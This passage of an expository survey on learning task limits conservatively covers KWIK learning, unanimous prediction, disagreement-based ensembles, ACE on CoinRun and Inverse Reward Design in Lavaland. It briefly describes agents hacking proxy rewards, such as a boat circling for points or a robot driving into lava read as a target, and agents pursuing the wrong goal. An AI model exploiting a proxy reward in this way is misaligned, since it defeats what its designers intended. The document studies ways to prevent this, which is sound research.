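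### Refusing can be cheaper than asking

Asking can take vastly more effort than refusing, even though it seems better. Suppose each file has n yes-or-no properties, such as "backed up" or "shared", and the true rule is that a file may be deleted if it has certain properties and lacks certain others. This rule is again a box, but with only two positions along each side.

A tightest-fit learner begins by refusing everything. When the user points out a file that it should have deleted, it requires later files to match that one on all n properties before it deletes them. Each later correction removes at least one requirement, so the learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, all of them false refusals. A KWIK learner must be certain before it refuses as well as before it accepts, and the number of questions it needs can grow like 2^(n/2). With 40 properties, the tightest-fit learner makes at most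 41 false refusals, while a KWIK learner can need about a million questions.

This supports the conservative approach in tasks where a false refusal does little harm. The tightest-fit learner can refuse a strange file without proving it is out of scope, so it doesn't need to know exactly where the scope ends. But the user has to notice and report the junk that remains.

### When the right rule is missing

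The KWIK guarantee assumes *realizability*, meaning that a correct rule is on the list from the start. Suppose the army actually wants to identify Soviet tanks that could attack, and the next picture shows a Soviet tank with no engine, parked outside a museum on a sunny day. All four rules accept it, so the learner wrongly accepts it too.

Nobody corrects the mistake, because a KWIK learner gets a label only when it abstains. Yes-or-no labels also never eliminate every remaining rule, so the learner can't discover that way that its list was wrong. When rules disagree, at least one implies "yes" and at least one "no", so some rule survives whichever label the person gives. The learner can therefore end up with a single wrong rule and never ask again.

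Designers can make this less likely by considering more kinds of rule. Li and colleagues describe running several KWIK learners together and abstaining if any of them abstains or they disagree. In their example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance from x to some unknown point, and the other that it lies on a straight line. The cases x = 2 with output 2, and x = 8 with output 4, fit both. For x = 1, the distance rule gives 3 and the line gives 5/3, so the combined learner asks for the answer, which is 3. Alone, each learner needs at most two questions, and together they need at most three. In general, k learners with limits B₁ to B_k need at most B₁ + … + B_k + (1 − k) questions.

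Adding kinds of rule in this way takes few extra resources, but the learner must still assume that one of the kinds contains the right rule. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) dropped this assumption and allowed the true rule to differ somewhat from every rule the learner can represent. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions even when all the rules are linear, meaning that they only multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. If the number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would take about a billion labels.

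Even assuming that one of the learner's candidate rules is correct, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK methods only for simple cases, such as short lists of rules and linear rules with few dimensions. They wanted a learner that would notice when none of its rules describes the world well, but left that as an open problem.

### The things that every rule accepts

Taylor and colleagues suggested that a conservative concept be the set of unambiguous positives, which can now be defined exactly as the things accepted by every rule that fits the examples. The system treats only these as part of the task. A burrito maker would make only what counts as a burrito under every meaning of the word that fits the examples, instead of whatever is most probably a burrito.

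The tightest-fit learner already accepts exactly the things that every box fitting the examples accepts, because it uses the smallest such box, which lies inside all the others.

But requiring unanimity doesn't settle which rules to include. In Yudkowsky's number example, the only numbers that all four rules accept are the original examples, because one of the rules is a list of just those numbers. If the designer leaves the list out, the system also accepts 7, 11 and 17. If the designer allows every possible rule, the system never accepts a new number. Someone still has to decide what makes a concept reasonable, but now does so by choosing which rules to consider. I think this is progress, since a designer can at least write the rules down and check them.

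In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) built a system that translates questions about US geography into database queries and replies "don't know" unless every translation rule consistent with its training examples gives the same query. They had in mind questions like "How many painkillers should I take?", where no answer is better than a wrong one.

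The system treats a question as a collection of words, each of which contributes some terms to the query. Suppose it has seen the translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It can then work out "area of Ohio" by arithmetic:

area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa

Every consistent rule has to satisfy this sum, so they all give the same answer, even though the system may not have identified which word contributes which term. If a question isn't a sum of this kind, the system abstains.

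The system checks only two of the consistent rules, even though there may be infinitely many. It picks one from the interior of the set of consistent rules and the other at random from a small region around the first. If any consistent rules give different answers to a question, these two will also give different answers with probability 1.

Khani and colleagues trained the system on 600 questions and tested it on 280. It made no mistakes and gave a complete query for 59% of the test questions. The best system at the time got 91.1% right but had no guarantee of correctness. The result is encouraging partly because the proof did not strictly apply, since the questions did not quite fit the system's assumptions.

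The test mostly involved familiar words in new combinations, but the meaning of "largest" also depended on the noun it described. It means longest in "largest river" and most populous or extensive in "largest city". A system that treats words separately might learn "largest" from cities and apply it wrongly to rivers, with every rule in agreement. Khani and colleagues avoided this by choosing pairs of neighbouring words as the basic units, so the system would abstain on "largest river" until it had evidence about that pair.

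### Networks trained to disagree

No one can list all the rules that a neural network might learn. Training several networks and treating their agreement as unanimity is an unreliable substitute, because they tend to learn the same simple rule. If five networks all rely on brightness, they will agree on the wrong answer for an American tank in the sun.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tried to make the rules differ. In their example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier may learn to look for the drain and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

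Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called *heads*, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Besides labelled training data, it needs unlabelled examples from the new setting. It minimises

error on labelled data + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads on unlabelled data) + λ₂ × (departure from the expected share of each label)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. *Mutual information* measures how much you can learn about one head's answers from another's. Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones show each animal equally often on each background. If both heads use the background, each one's answer determines the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one uses the animal and the other the background, their answers are independent, and the mutual information is 0. It is also 1 bit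 when one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, which is useful because both heads are then using the same feature. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

DivDis then finds the unlabelled cases on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the head that best matches those labels. One picture of a cow in the desert could be enough. Like a KWIK learner, DivDis asks about cases where the candidate rules disagree, but it then uses the chosen head for all later cases and doesn't go on abstaining.

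Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds in which every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the worst combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. On tumour images from a hospital that was not in the training data, it scored 90.4%, while the best of five other methods scored 86.7%. But on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it scored only 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for an older method, when the researchers tuned both with information about the groups.

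The bird test again combined familiar things in new ways. The training pictures showed both the birds and the backgrounds, and the network only had to separate them. The tumour images were new cases of a familiar kind. Neither test introduced an unfamiliar kind of object or split a category by a feature the network could not previously detect.

*Agree to Disagree* proposes a similar method, which trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on data from elsewhere. Such methods turned out to be sensitive to design choices. In tests on the bird pictures and another standard collection, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that the second-best design choice could reduce accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. Training more rules did not solve the problem in practice. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*,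 Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) also point out that training models to disagree on supplied examples takes a lot of computation.

A more basic gap between these methods and the theory is the number of rules they compare. A KWIK learner can rely on agreement because it keeps every rule on its list that fits the evidence. A classifier with two heads compares only two rules, so their agreement is weak evidence about the many others that fit the same pictures.

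### A coin in a new place

Stuart Armstrong applied the idea to an agent's goals. His approach, *concept extrapolation*, is meant for cases where the features behind a goal stop working, which he called "model splintering" on AXRP. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested an algorithm called ACE on a video game of that name, in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava.

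During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. An ordinary agent, trained on 100,000 levels, would run past the coin and jump up and down against the right wall.

ACE first explored 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward. It compared what it saw there with its training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each and picked the coin. The agent then trained on the changed levels, using its own estimate of that reward. The researchers also tried a "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two rewards.

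| Agent | Share of 50,000 test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps rightward at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the reward | 71.70% |

The first row matters because the agent often bumps into the coin on the way. Ordinary training raised the rate at which it got the coin by less than 4 points, whereas ACE with one human choice raised it by about 16. With so many test levels, lucky coin placement can't explain the difference. The agent also began turning back for coins it had passed. It still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, though some of those failures may be due to poor play rather than the wrong goal.

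The result has other limits. ACE is a proprietary algorithm owned by Aligned AI, the company Armstrong co-founded, which makes it harder for others to check. It also needed examples from the new levels to form the second hypothesis. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many examples and wanted eventually to need none. Averaging works in this game because an agent can get the coin and then go to the right, but an agent can't do both when the goals conflict, as with deleting a file and keeping it.

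The coin was a familiar object in a new place. A harder test of task limits would be a game where some coins are counterfeit, or where the agent meets an object only partly like a coin.

Later work on ACE returned to classification. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) consider training data in which a misleading feature always matches the label, and look for several concepts that fit the data. They make the disagreement selective to avoid a weakness of requiring independent heads. If 90% of the cows in the new pictures still stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, the animal rule and the background rule should agree on 90% of the pictures, so forcing them to be independent would spoil at least one of them.

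### Looking for a rule that dissents

DivDis chooses one rule, but a system could instead abstain wherever it can find a plausible rule that disagrees. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes Rejectron, an algorithm that does this. Rejectron starts with a classifier trained on labelled data and looks for another that agrees with it on the training distribution but disagrees on unlabelled cases from the new setting. It abstains on the cases where the two differ, then repeats the search. For the tank classifier, the search might find the brightness rule, and the system would abstain on American tanks in the sun.

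This approach belongs to a framework called *PQ learning*, named for the training distribution, P, and the new one, Q. If Q can differ from P in any way, no method can guarantee good answers on every case without further assumptions about what stays the same. A classifier that can abstain avoids this problem because it doesn't have to answer every case. *Learning When to Stop* extends the approach to systems that copy an expert's actions and then must work in a setting where the same actions have different effects.

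Searching for a plausible rule that disagrees suits neural networks better than listing every rule, and it doesn't rely on two heads happening to cover the important possibilities. But the search can only find rules that the system can represent. If the system receives only the age and size of each file, the search can't find a rule that singles out the password.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses less computation by looking for disagreement among earlier versions of the same network. It saves copies of the network during training and compares their labels with the final ones. The system accepts a picture's label if it last changed near the start of training, and abstains if it changed near the end. This should catch cases that were hard for the network to learn. It seems less likely to catch the tank problem, because a network that learned the brightness rule early would probably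 keep giving the same labels.

*CHASE* (2026) judges from a sequence of measurements whether two things are connected. It uses competing hypotheses and a separate selector that decides whether to answer or abstain. *CHASE* trains the selector on simulated cases where it is already known whether the evidence is ambiguous. This is a sensible way to teach abstention when ambiguity comes in known forms, but with task limits, the dangerous ambiguities are usually ones that nobody has labelled.

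All of these methods become less useful the more they abstain. *BARS* (2026) cites a proof that if a system's basic error rate is above a certain threshold, any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution must abstain on a fixed fraction of cases. If a classifier would be wrong on 10% of all cases and its users will tolerate errors on only 1%, it must abstain on at least 9%, even if it could pick out exactly the cases it would get wrong.

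It can also be hard to tell whether a system has become better at abstaining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares language models trained to abstain with models that answer normally and use a separate confidence test to determine when to abstain. It finds that the apparent advantage of training comes mostly from better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain. For example, a model that improves from 60 to 75 correct answers out of 100 will make fewer mistakes even if it skips questions at random.

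## Inverse reward design in a grid world with unforeseen lava

Designers often set an agent's task by writing a reward function instead of labelling examples. The function gives a number to every situation, including those the designer never thought about, so it seems to leave the agent nothing to work out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, much as a KWIK learner treats its labelled cases. Several reward functions may fit that evidence, and the agent should be careful where they disagree.

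In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot, Rob, to reach a pot of gold quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She tests Rob on dirt and grass, but it later works somewhere with lava. Her reward relies on a terrain recognition system that wasn't trained on lava, so the system's output there is meaningless, the reward is arbitrary, and Rob may drive straight in. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a similar example of a robot that goes to all 50 US states, whose designers forget that Hawaii is one of the states.

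The function Alice writes down is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that would express what she wants in every situation, including those with lava. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) infers a probability distribution over true rewards from the proxy and the training environment Alice wrote it for. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in that environment, as judged by the true reward. If Alice's reward makes Rob go round the lawn, she probably wants Rob to keep off it. But Rob can't learn what she wants it to do about lava from the number her reward gives to lava, because that number never affected anything she saw Rob do.

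### From the proxy to the true reward

A *trajectory*, written ξ, is one complete route through the environment. Its features, φ(ξ), are a list of counts, such as four steps on dirt, two on grass and none on lava. A list of weights, w, gives the reward for one unit of each feature. The trajectory's reward, w·φ(ξ), is the sum of each count multiplied by its weight.

Let w̃ be the weights in Alice's proxy, w* the true weights and M̃ the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her choice of proxy as

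P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term φ̃ is the average feature counts that Alice expects Rob to produce in M̃ by following the proxy, so w*·φ̃ is the true reward the proxy earns there. To work out φ̃, the model assumes that Rob takes each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)), which makes good routes likely but allows some mistakes. The number β measures how good Alice is at choosing. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and if β is very large, she nearly always picks one of the best.

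Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability that w is the true list of weights. Z̃(w) is a *normalizing constant*, the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. (If the possible proxies form a continuum, the sum becomes an integral.)

Suppose Alice's test ground has two routes to the gold. One takes six steps on dirt, and the other is a shortcut with two steps on dirt and two on grass. Each dirt step has a reward of −1, and Rob thinks a grass step is equally likely to have a reward of −1 or −3. Alice writes a proxy that leads Rob to take the dirt route. For simplicity, suppose β is 1, Rob follows its proxy exactly, and the only other proxy Alice could have written would lead it to take the shortcut.

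| True cost of a grass step | True reward, dirt route | True reward, shortcut | Probability that Alice picks the dirt proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −4 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12 |
| 3 | −6 | −8 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88 |

Since the priors are equal, Rob's posterior probability that grass costs 3 is 0.88. With β at 2, it would be 0.98.

The dirt route earns −6 whatever the reward for grass, so exp(β w·φ̃) is the same in both rows. All the evidence for one row over the other comes from Z̃(w), which includes the shortcut Alice could have chosen but didn't.

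People interpret language in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this reading *pragmatic*, and some model it with two levels of Bayesian reasoning. The speaker chooses words for an imaginary listener who takes everything literally, and the real listener works out what such a speaker probably meant. In IRD, Alice is the speaker, the imaginary listener is a robot that follows the proxy literally, and Rob is the real listener who reasons about her choice.

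### Computing the normalizing constant

In the published reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (NIPS 2017), a reviewer argued that the sum in this constant should run over true rewards, not proxies, but later accepted the authors' clarification. Rob has to calculate Z̃(w), the sum over proxies, because it changes with w. Bayes' rule also includes a sum over true rewards, but that sum is the same for every w, so Rob can ignore it when comparing one w with another.

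That is easy with two proxies. But if there are 50 weights and each can take ten values, there are 10⁵⁰ proxies, and Rob would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find its φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a manageable sample of proxies and adds up their terms:

Z̃(w) ≈ exp(w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the vector of feature counts Rob gets by optimising the sampled weights wᵢ, and φ_w is the vector it gets by optimising w. "Inverse Reward Design" includes φ_w because it helped in practice. A small sample might contain no proxy that does well under w, which would make Alice's proxy look like a better choice than it was.

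The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with one over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent watches someone perform a task and infers the reward they are pursuing. Rob uses Alice's proxy to plan a route in the training environment, treats that route as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward the expert was pursuing. The more skilled Rob thinks Alice is, the more demonstrations it assumes. In the grass example, where each proxy leads to one route and β is 1, the result is again 0.88.

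With either the exact constant or this second approximation, adding the same amount to the reward of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, because the amount cancels out. A hypothesis therefore doesn't become more probable just because it assigns high rewards to everything. But Rob also can't learn from the posterior how good any route is in absolute terms, which causes trouble when Rob has to plan.

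### Why the lava weight keeps its prior

We can split the weights w into u, for the terrain on the test ground, and ℓ, for lava. No trajectory there includes any lava, so for every proxy

w·φ̃ = u·φ̃ᵤ + ℓ × 0 = u·φ̃ᵤ

where φ̃ᵤ is the counts for the familiar terrain. Every term of Z̃(w) loses ℓ in the same way, so the posterior becomes

P(u, ℓ | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(u, ℓ) × exp(β u·φ̃ᵤ) / Z̃(u)

If the prior treats u and ℓ as independent, P(u, ℓ) is P(u) × P(ℓ), and summing over u leaves

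P(ℓ | w̃, M̃) = P(ℓ)

so the posterior on the lava weight equals the prior. It makes no difference whether Alice's own reward gave lava 0, 7 or −100, because the number never affected φ̃.

In the grass example, suppose Rob also thinks lava is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, which makes four hypotheses. After seeing the proxy, Rob gives probability 0.44 to each of the two in which the penalty for grass is 3, and 0.06 to each of the two in which it is 1. The chance that lava is bad is still 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.5.

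The result changes if the prior links the two weights. For example, Rob might start out thinking that a designer who cares about grass probably cares about unusual ground in general. Learning about the grass would then change Rob's beliefs about lava, but only as far as the prior links the two.

Lava also has to be missing from the whole test ground, not just from the route Rob took. The dirt route never touched grass, but it was good evidence about grass because Rob could have taken a shortcut across it. Rob therefore needs to know what Alice's test ground contained. Suppose he wrongly believes that it had a two-step path over one lava cell and a six-step path around it, and that her proxy sent him over the lava. With a step costing 1 and β at 1, Alice would almost certainly choose such a proxy if lava were worth +5, and would choose it with probability 0.27 if lava were worth −5. Rob would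 then raise the probability that lava is good from 0.5 to 0.79.

On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described two ways to understand the training environment. It can be the setting in which designers tested the system. For example, a company making household robots might build a warehouse full of mock living rooms and have engineers adjust the reward until the robots behaved well there. The company would then have a record of what the tests included. The training environment can also be whatever the designer had in mind, which an agent can't look up and has to estimate to follow instructions well. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that the model leaves out some evidence, because people choose test environments partly to communicate what they care about.

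Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure in bits how much a proxy reveals about the true reward. For rewards that score only outcomes, they give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. In Alice's case, with an independent prior, the proxy contains zero bits about lava. Marklund and colleagues assume that the proxy, given the true reward, is independent of the agent's environment, and their agent treats the proxy as the true reward. IRD instead uses the connection between the proxy and the training environment to work out which parts of the proxy to distrust. This doesn't supply any of the missing information, so Rob still needs a way to act without it.

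### Crossing the lava or going round

Suppose Rob is now in the new environment. Each step gives a reward of −1, and crossing a lava cell adds either +5 or −5 with equal probability. Rob can take a two-step path that crosses one lava cell or a six-step detour. The last row of the table gives a longer detour, for a map without the six-step one.

| Route | If lava is worth +5 | If lava is worth −5 | Average | Worst case |
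|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, crossing one lava cell | 3 | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| Six-step detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Eight-step detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

An agent that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, because −2 is better than −6. Averaging over many possible rewards gives the same plan as using the average reward, which here is 0 for lava, so Rob would work out exactly how uncertain it is and then plan without using that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell didn't think this was irrational given Rob's beliefs, since for all Rob knows, the unfamiliar red terrain is a magic carpet that would carry it to the gold.

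*Risk-averse planning* means choosing the plan that does best under the worst reward still considered plausible. A risk-averse Rob takes the six-step detour, because its worst-case total of −6 is better than the −7 for crossing the lava. But if the only detour takes eight steps, Rob also crosses the lava, because −7 is better than −8.

The protection therefore depends on how bad lava can be under the prior. If the worst plausible value is −L, Rob makes any detour shorter than 2 + L steps, which is up to 6 steps when L is 5 and up to 101 when L is 100. Nothing Alice did on her test ground helps to set L. A NIPS reviewer asked what designers should do about the prior, but didn't expect one answer to suit every case.

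Some priors have no worst value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a finite set of weights from the posterior and use the worst of those, so the result depends on how many they draw. Suppose the prior on lava is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The lowest of 10 draws will be about −8 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 about −16. With enough computing time for the extra draws, Rob would become willing to walk roughly eight steps further to avoid lava, even though its beliefs about lava had not changed.

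On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called his own use of a normal prior "lazy". He thought the prior should give catastrophes more probability, and agreed with the interviewer that the extra probability would have to be on the bad side only. For example, lava might be worth −100 with probability 0.1 and +5 with probability 0.9, an average of −5.5. Crossing would then earn −7.5 on average, so even an agent that maximised expected reward would prefer the six-step detour. He saw risk aversion as a way to get similar behaviour without specifying exactly how likely each kind of catastrophe is.

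Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, thought worst-case planning too cautious for many jobs. A self-driving car should slow down or change lanes for an unfamiliar object in the road, but a robot vacuum cleaner can probably risk an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. They choose the plan that maximises

λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward over the worst few per cent of cases)

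where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about ordinary performance. With the six-step detour, crossing scores −2λ − 7(1 − λ), which beats −6 when λ is above 0.2. This seems a better way to run a vacuum cleaner than assuming that every red carpet is lava. But it doesn't remove the dependence on the prior, and somebody still has to choose λ.

### Measuring rewards from a common point

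Hadfield-Menell said that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. The cause was the constant that the posterior leaves undetermined.

If we subtract 20 from every route's reward under the hypothesis that lava is good, the hypothesis still ranks the lava crossing and the six-step detour in the same order, and the evidence for it hasn't changed. But the worst case is now −17 for crossing and −26 for the detour, so a risk-averse Rob crosses. In theory, an agent that maximises expected reward doesn't have this problem, because the subtraction lowers both averages by 10. Comparing worst cases fails because it compares rewards across hypotheses, and each hypothesis may have a different arbitrary zero.

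The remedy is to pick a *reference point* that every hypothesis must value at zero. The original example had one without mentioning it, since the two hypotheses agreed about everything except lava. But the choice of reference can decide the plan:

| Route that both hypotheses value at 0 | Worst case for crossing | Worst case for the detour | Rob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detour | −1 | 0 | Detour |
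| The lava crossing | 0 | −9 | Crossing |

Crossing earns 9 more than the detour if lava is good and 1 less if it is bad. Rob takes the detour when that is the reference, because crossing could lose 1, and crosses when that is the reference, because the detour could lose 9. In either case, Rob leaves the reference route only if every plausible reward favours leaving it. Khani and colleagues used the same unanimity rule for database queries, with "don't know" in place of the reference route.

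So the designer has to specify what Rob should do when it is unsure, because Rob can't infer this from its uncertainty. The AXRP interviewer asked whether an agent that guesses what its designer meant would be harder to predict than a program that does exactly what it is told. Hadfield-Menell answered that the designer sets the predictable part of the behaviour through the reference point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. If every hypothesis gives the starting state 0, Rob tends to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. If every hypothesis gives 0 to the average features from the training environment, Rob falls back on terrain like that of its training routes. The third choice subtracts from each hypothesis the amount

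cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ

which roughly measures how much reward is available under the weights wᵢ. Rob then prefers routes that compare well with the alternatives under every hypothesis. In the lava example, if crossing and the six-step detour are the only routes, this gives crossing a worst case of −1.3 and the detour −9.0, so Rob crosses. Missing a reward of +5 counts as a bigger loss than suffering the −5, because in the bad case the detour is nearly as poor as the lava.

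The average features from training worked best as the reference in a preliminary comparison. The researchers thought this was because the new maps resembled the old ones, so Rob could usually find a route like those it had taken before. They expected the best reference to vary with the situation. A robot in a burning building, for example, should probably not default to staying where it is.

Brown and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator had walked only on white cells and had not shown what to do in one corner, where the quickest way out crossed red cells. An agent that planned only for the worst few per cent of plausible rewards took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the white route was longer. When the agent measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. A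 penalty on white cells would lower the demonstrator's reward too, so that risk mattered less than the risk of crossing red, which the demonstrator had never taken. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that such an agent can still outperform the demonstrator in states whose value it is confident about.

### One worst reward or a new one at every step

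Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to decide how often Rob could switch to a different worst case. Rob can judge each whole trajectory by the one sampled reward that is worst for it:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Or it can take the worst sampled reward separately at every state s_t along the way:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s_t)

The per-step version is more conservative. Suppose Rob finds both lava and ice, and has two sampled rewards. One gives lava +5 and ice −5, and the other gives the reverse. A three-step path crosses one cell of each. If Rob judges the path as a whole, it earns −3 under either reward, so Rob prefers it to an eight-step detour. If Rob judges each step separately, both cells count as −5 and the path earns −13, so Rob takes the detour. The per-step version therefore guards against a reward that rates both cells as bad, even though neither sampled reward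 does.

The per-step version was still substantially more robust in their tests. They suspected this was because Rob has only a limited sample of rewards. Suppose a path crosses three unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and each sampled reward has a one in ten chance of rating each kind as very bad, independently of the others. The per-step version only needs each kind to get a very bad rating from at least one sample, and with 50 samples there is a 98% chance of that. The whole-trajectory version judges the path by a single sample, and there is only about a 5% chance that at least one of the 50 rates all three kinds as very bad. The per-step version is also easier to plan with, because it gives each state one fixed pessimistic reward, while the whole-trajectory version no longer reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

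### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested IRD in a simulated grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment compared a robot that followed the proxy reward literally with robots that used IRD and risk-averse planning, one for each approximation of the normalizing constant. It measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

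In two simple conditions, Rob has ready-made features for types of terrain. The *side-effect* condition is the situation in Alice's story. Rob has a feature for lava, but training gives no evidence about its weight, so a risk-averse Rob avoids it.

The *reward-hacking* condition models rewards that an agent can exploit, as in a racing game where a boat circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Rob has two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training, so a reward that depends on either one produces the same behaviour. On the test maps, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as a target. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. A lava cell is worth 1 if the true reward depends on the second sensor and −0.2 if it depends on the first, while a real target is worth 1 either way. A robot that follows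 a proxy based on the second sensor may drive to the lava if it is closer than the real target, but a risk-averse Rob goes to the cell that both sensors read as a target.

These conditions make the task easier for Rob than it would be in practice, because real robots seldom have a feature for something nobody foresaw. In two harder conditions, Rob received only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain type, and none of the numbers stood for lava. The proxy was meant to give 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the *raw-observation* condition, the researchers used linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain to fit weights that predicted those rewards from the 50 numbers. In the *classifier* condition, a program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy depended only on the label.

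When Rob works with the raw numbers, IRD can still detect that lava's reward is uncertain, even though Rob has no concept of lava. The familiar terrain reveals only some combinations of the 50 weights. Lava cells have a different mix of numbers, so their reward also depends on other combinations. The reward functions that fit the training behaviour therefore assign different values to lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported the results in bar charts without printed values. The scale runs from 0 to 0.4 for the simple conditions and from 0 to 0.8 for the harder ones. The IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot in both simple conditions, and the results were similar in the raw-observation condition. All the robots did much worse in the classifier condition.

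One reason is that a single misleading label can send the literal robot into lava. Suppose a map has five lava cells and the classifier has a one in three chance of labelling each of them a target. The chance that it mislabels at least one is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. IRD's problem was also harder here because the proxy was no longer a linear function of the 50 numbers. Rob first had to find a linear reward that explained the behaviour and then work out how uncertain to be about it.

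The experiments support the central claim that one method of inference can reduce both side effects and reward hacking. But they measured only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. How long the detours were and how often Rob reached the target matter just as much for judging whether the caution was worthwhile. The researchers chose the proxies at random in the simple conditions and fixed them in advance in the harder ones, so the experiments didn't test whether real designers choose rewards the way IRD assumes. One NIPS reviewer asked for a realistic problem with a reward written by a human, and another asked what the error bars in the charts represented. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) later applied similar caution to robot navigation, with rewards learned from demonstrations.

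### Pots of gold and rewards that no weights can express

A risk-averse Rob avoids good surprises along with bad ones. Suppose an unfamiliar cell on the two-step path is equally likely to be lava worth −5 or a second pot of gold worth +100. The path would earn 45.5 on average, but Rob takes the six-step detour because the path's worst case is still −7. This is a false refusal, and it may happen every time Rob meets something new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that Rob would need to ask its designer further questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea.

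Their model is also simple in treating Alice's mistakes as random, though a designer may make the same mistake repeatedly. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends IRD to several training environments, with a separate proxy for each, and assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward. That is reasonable if Alice's errors are random. But if she always underestimates how much people care about their lawns, ten proxies with the same bias would make Rob more confident of the wrong answer.

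The most serious limit is on the rewards Rob can consider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the prior gives some probability to the true reward, or at least to a good approximation. They warn that IRD would probably fail if Rob described each cell by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour.

We can see why by giving the cells pure colours, with yellow targets, green grass and red lava. Yellow light is an equal mixture of red and green, so any weighted sum of the three colours must satisfy

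reward for target = reward for lava + reward for grass

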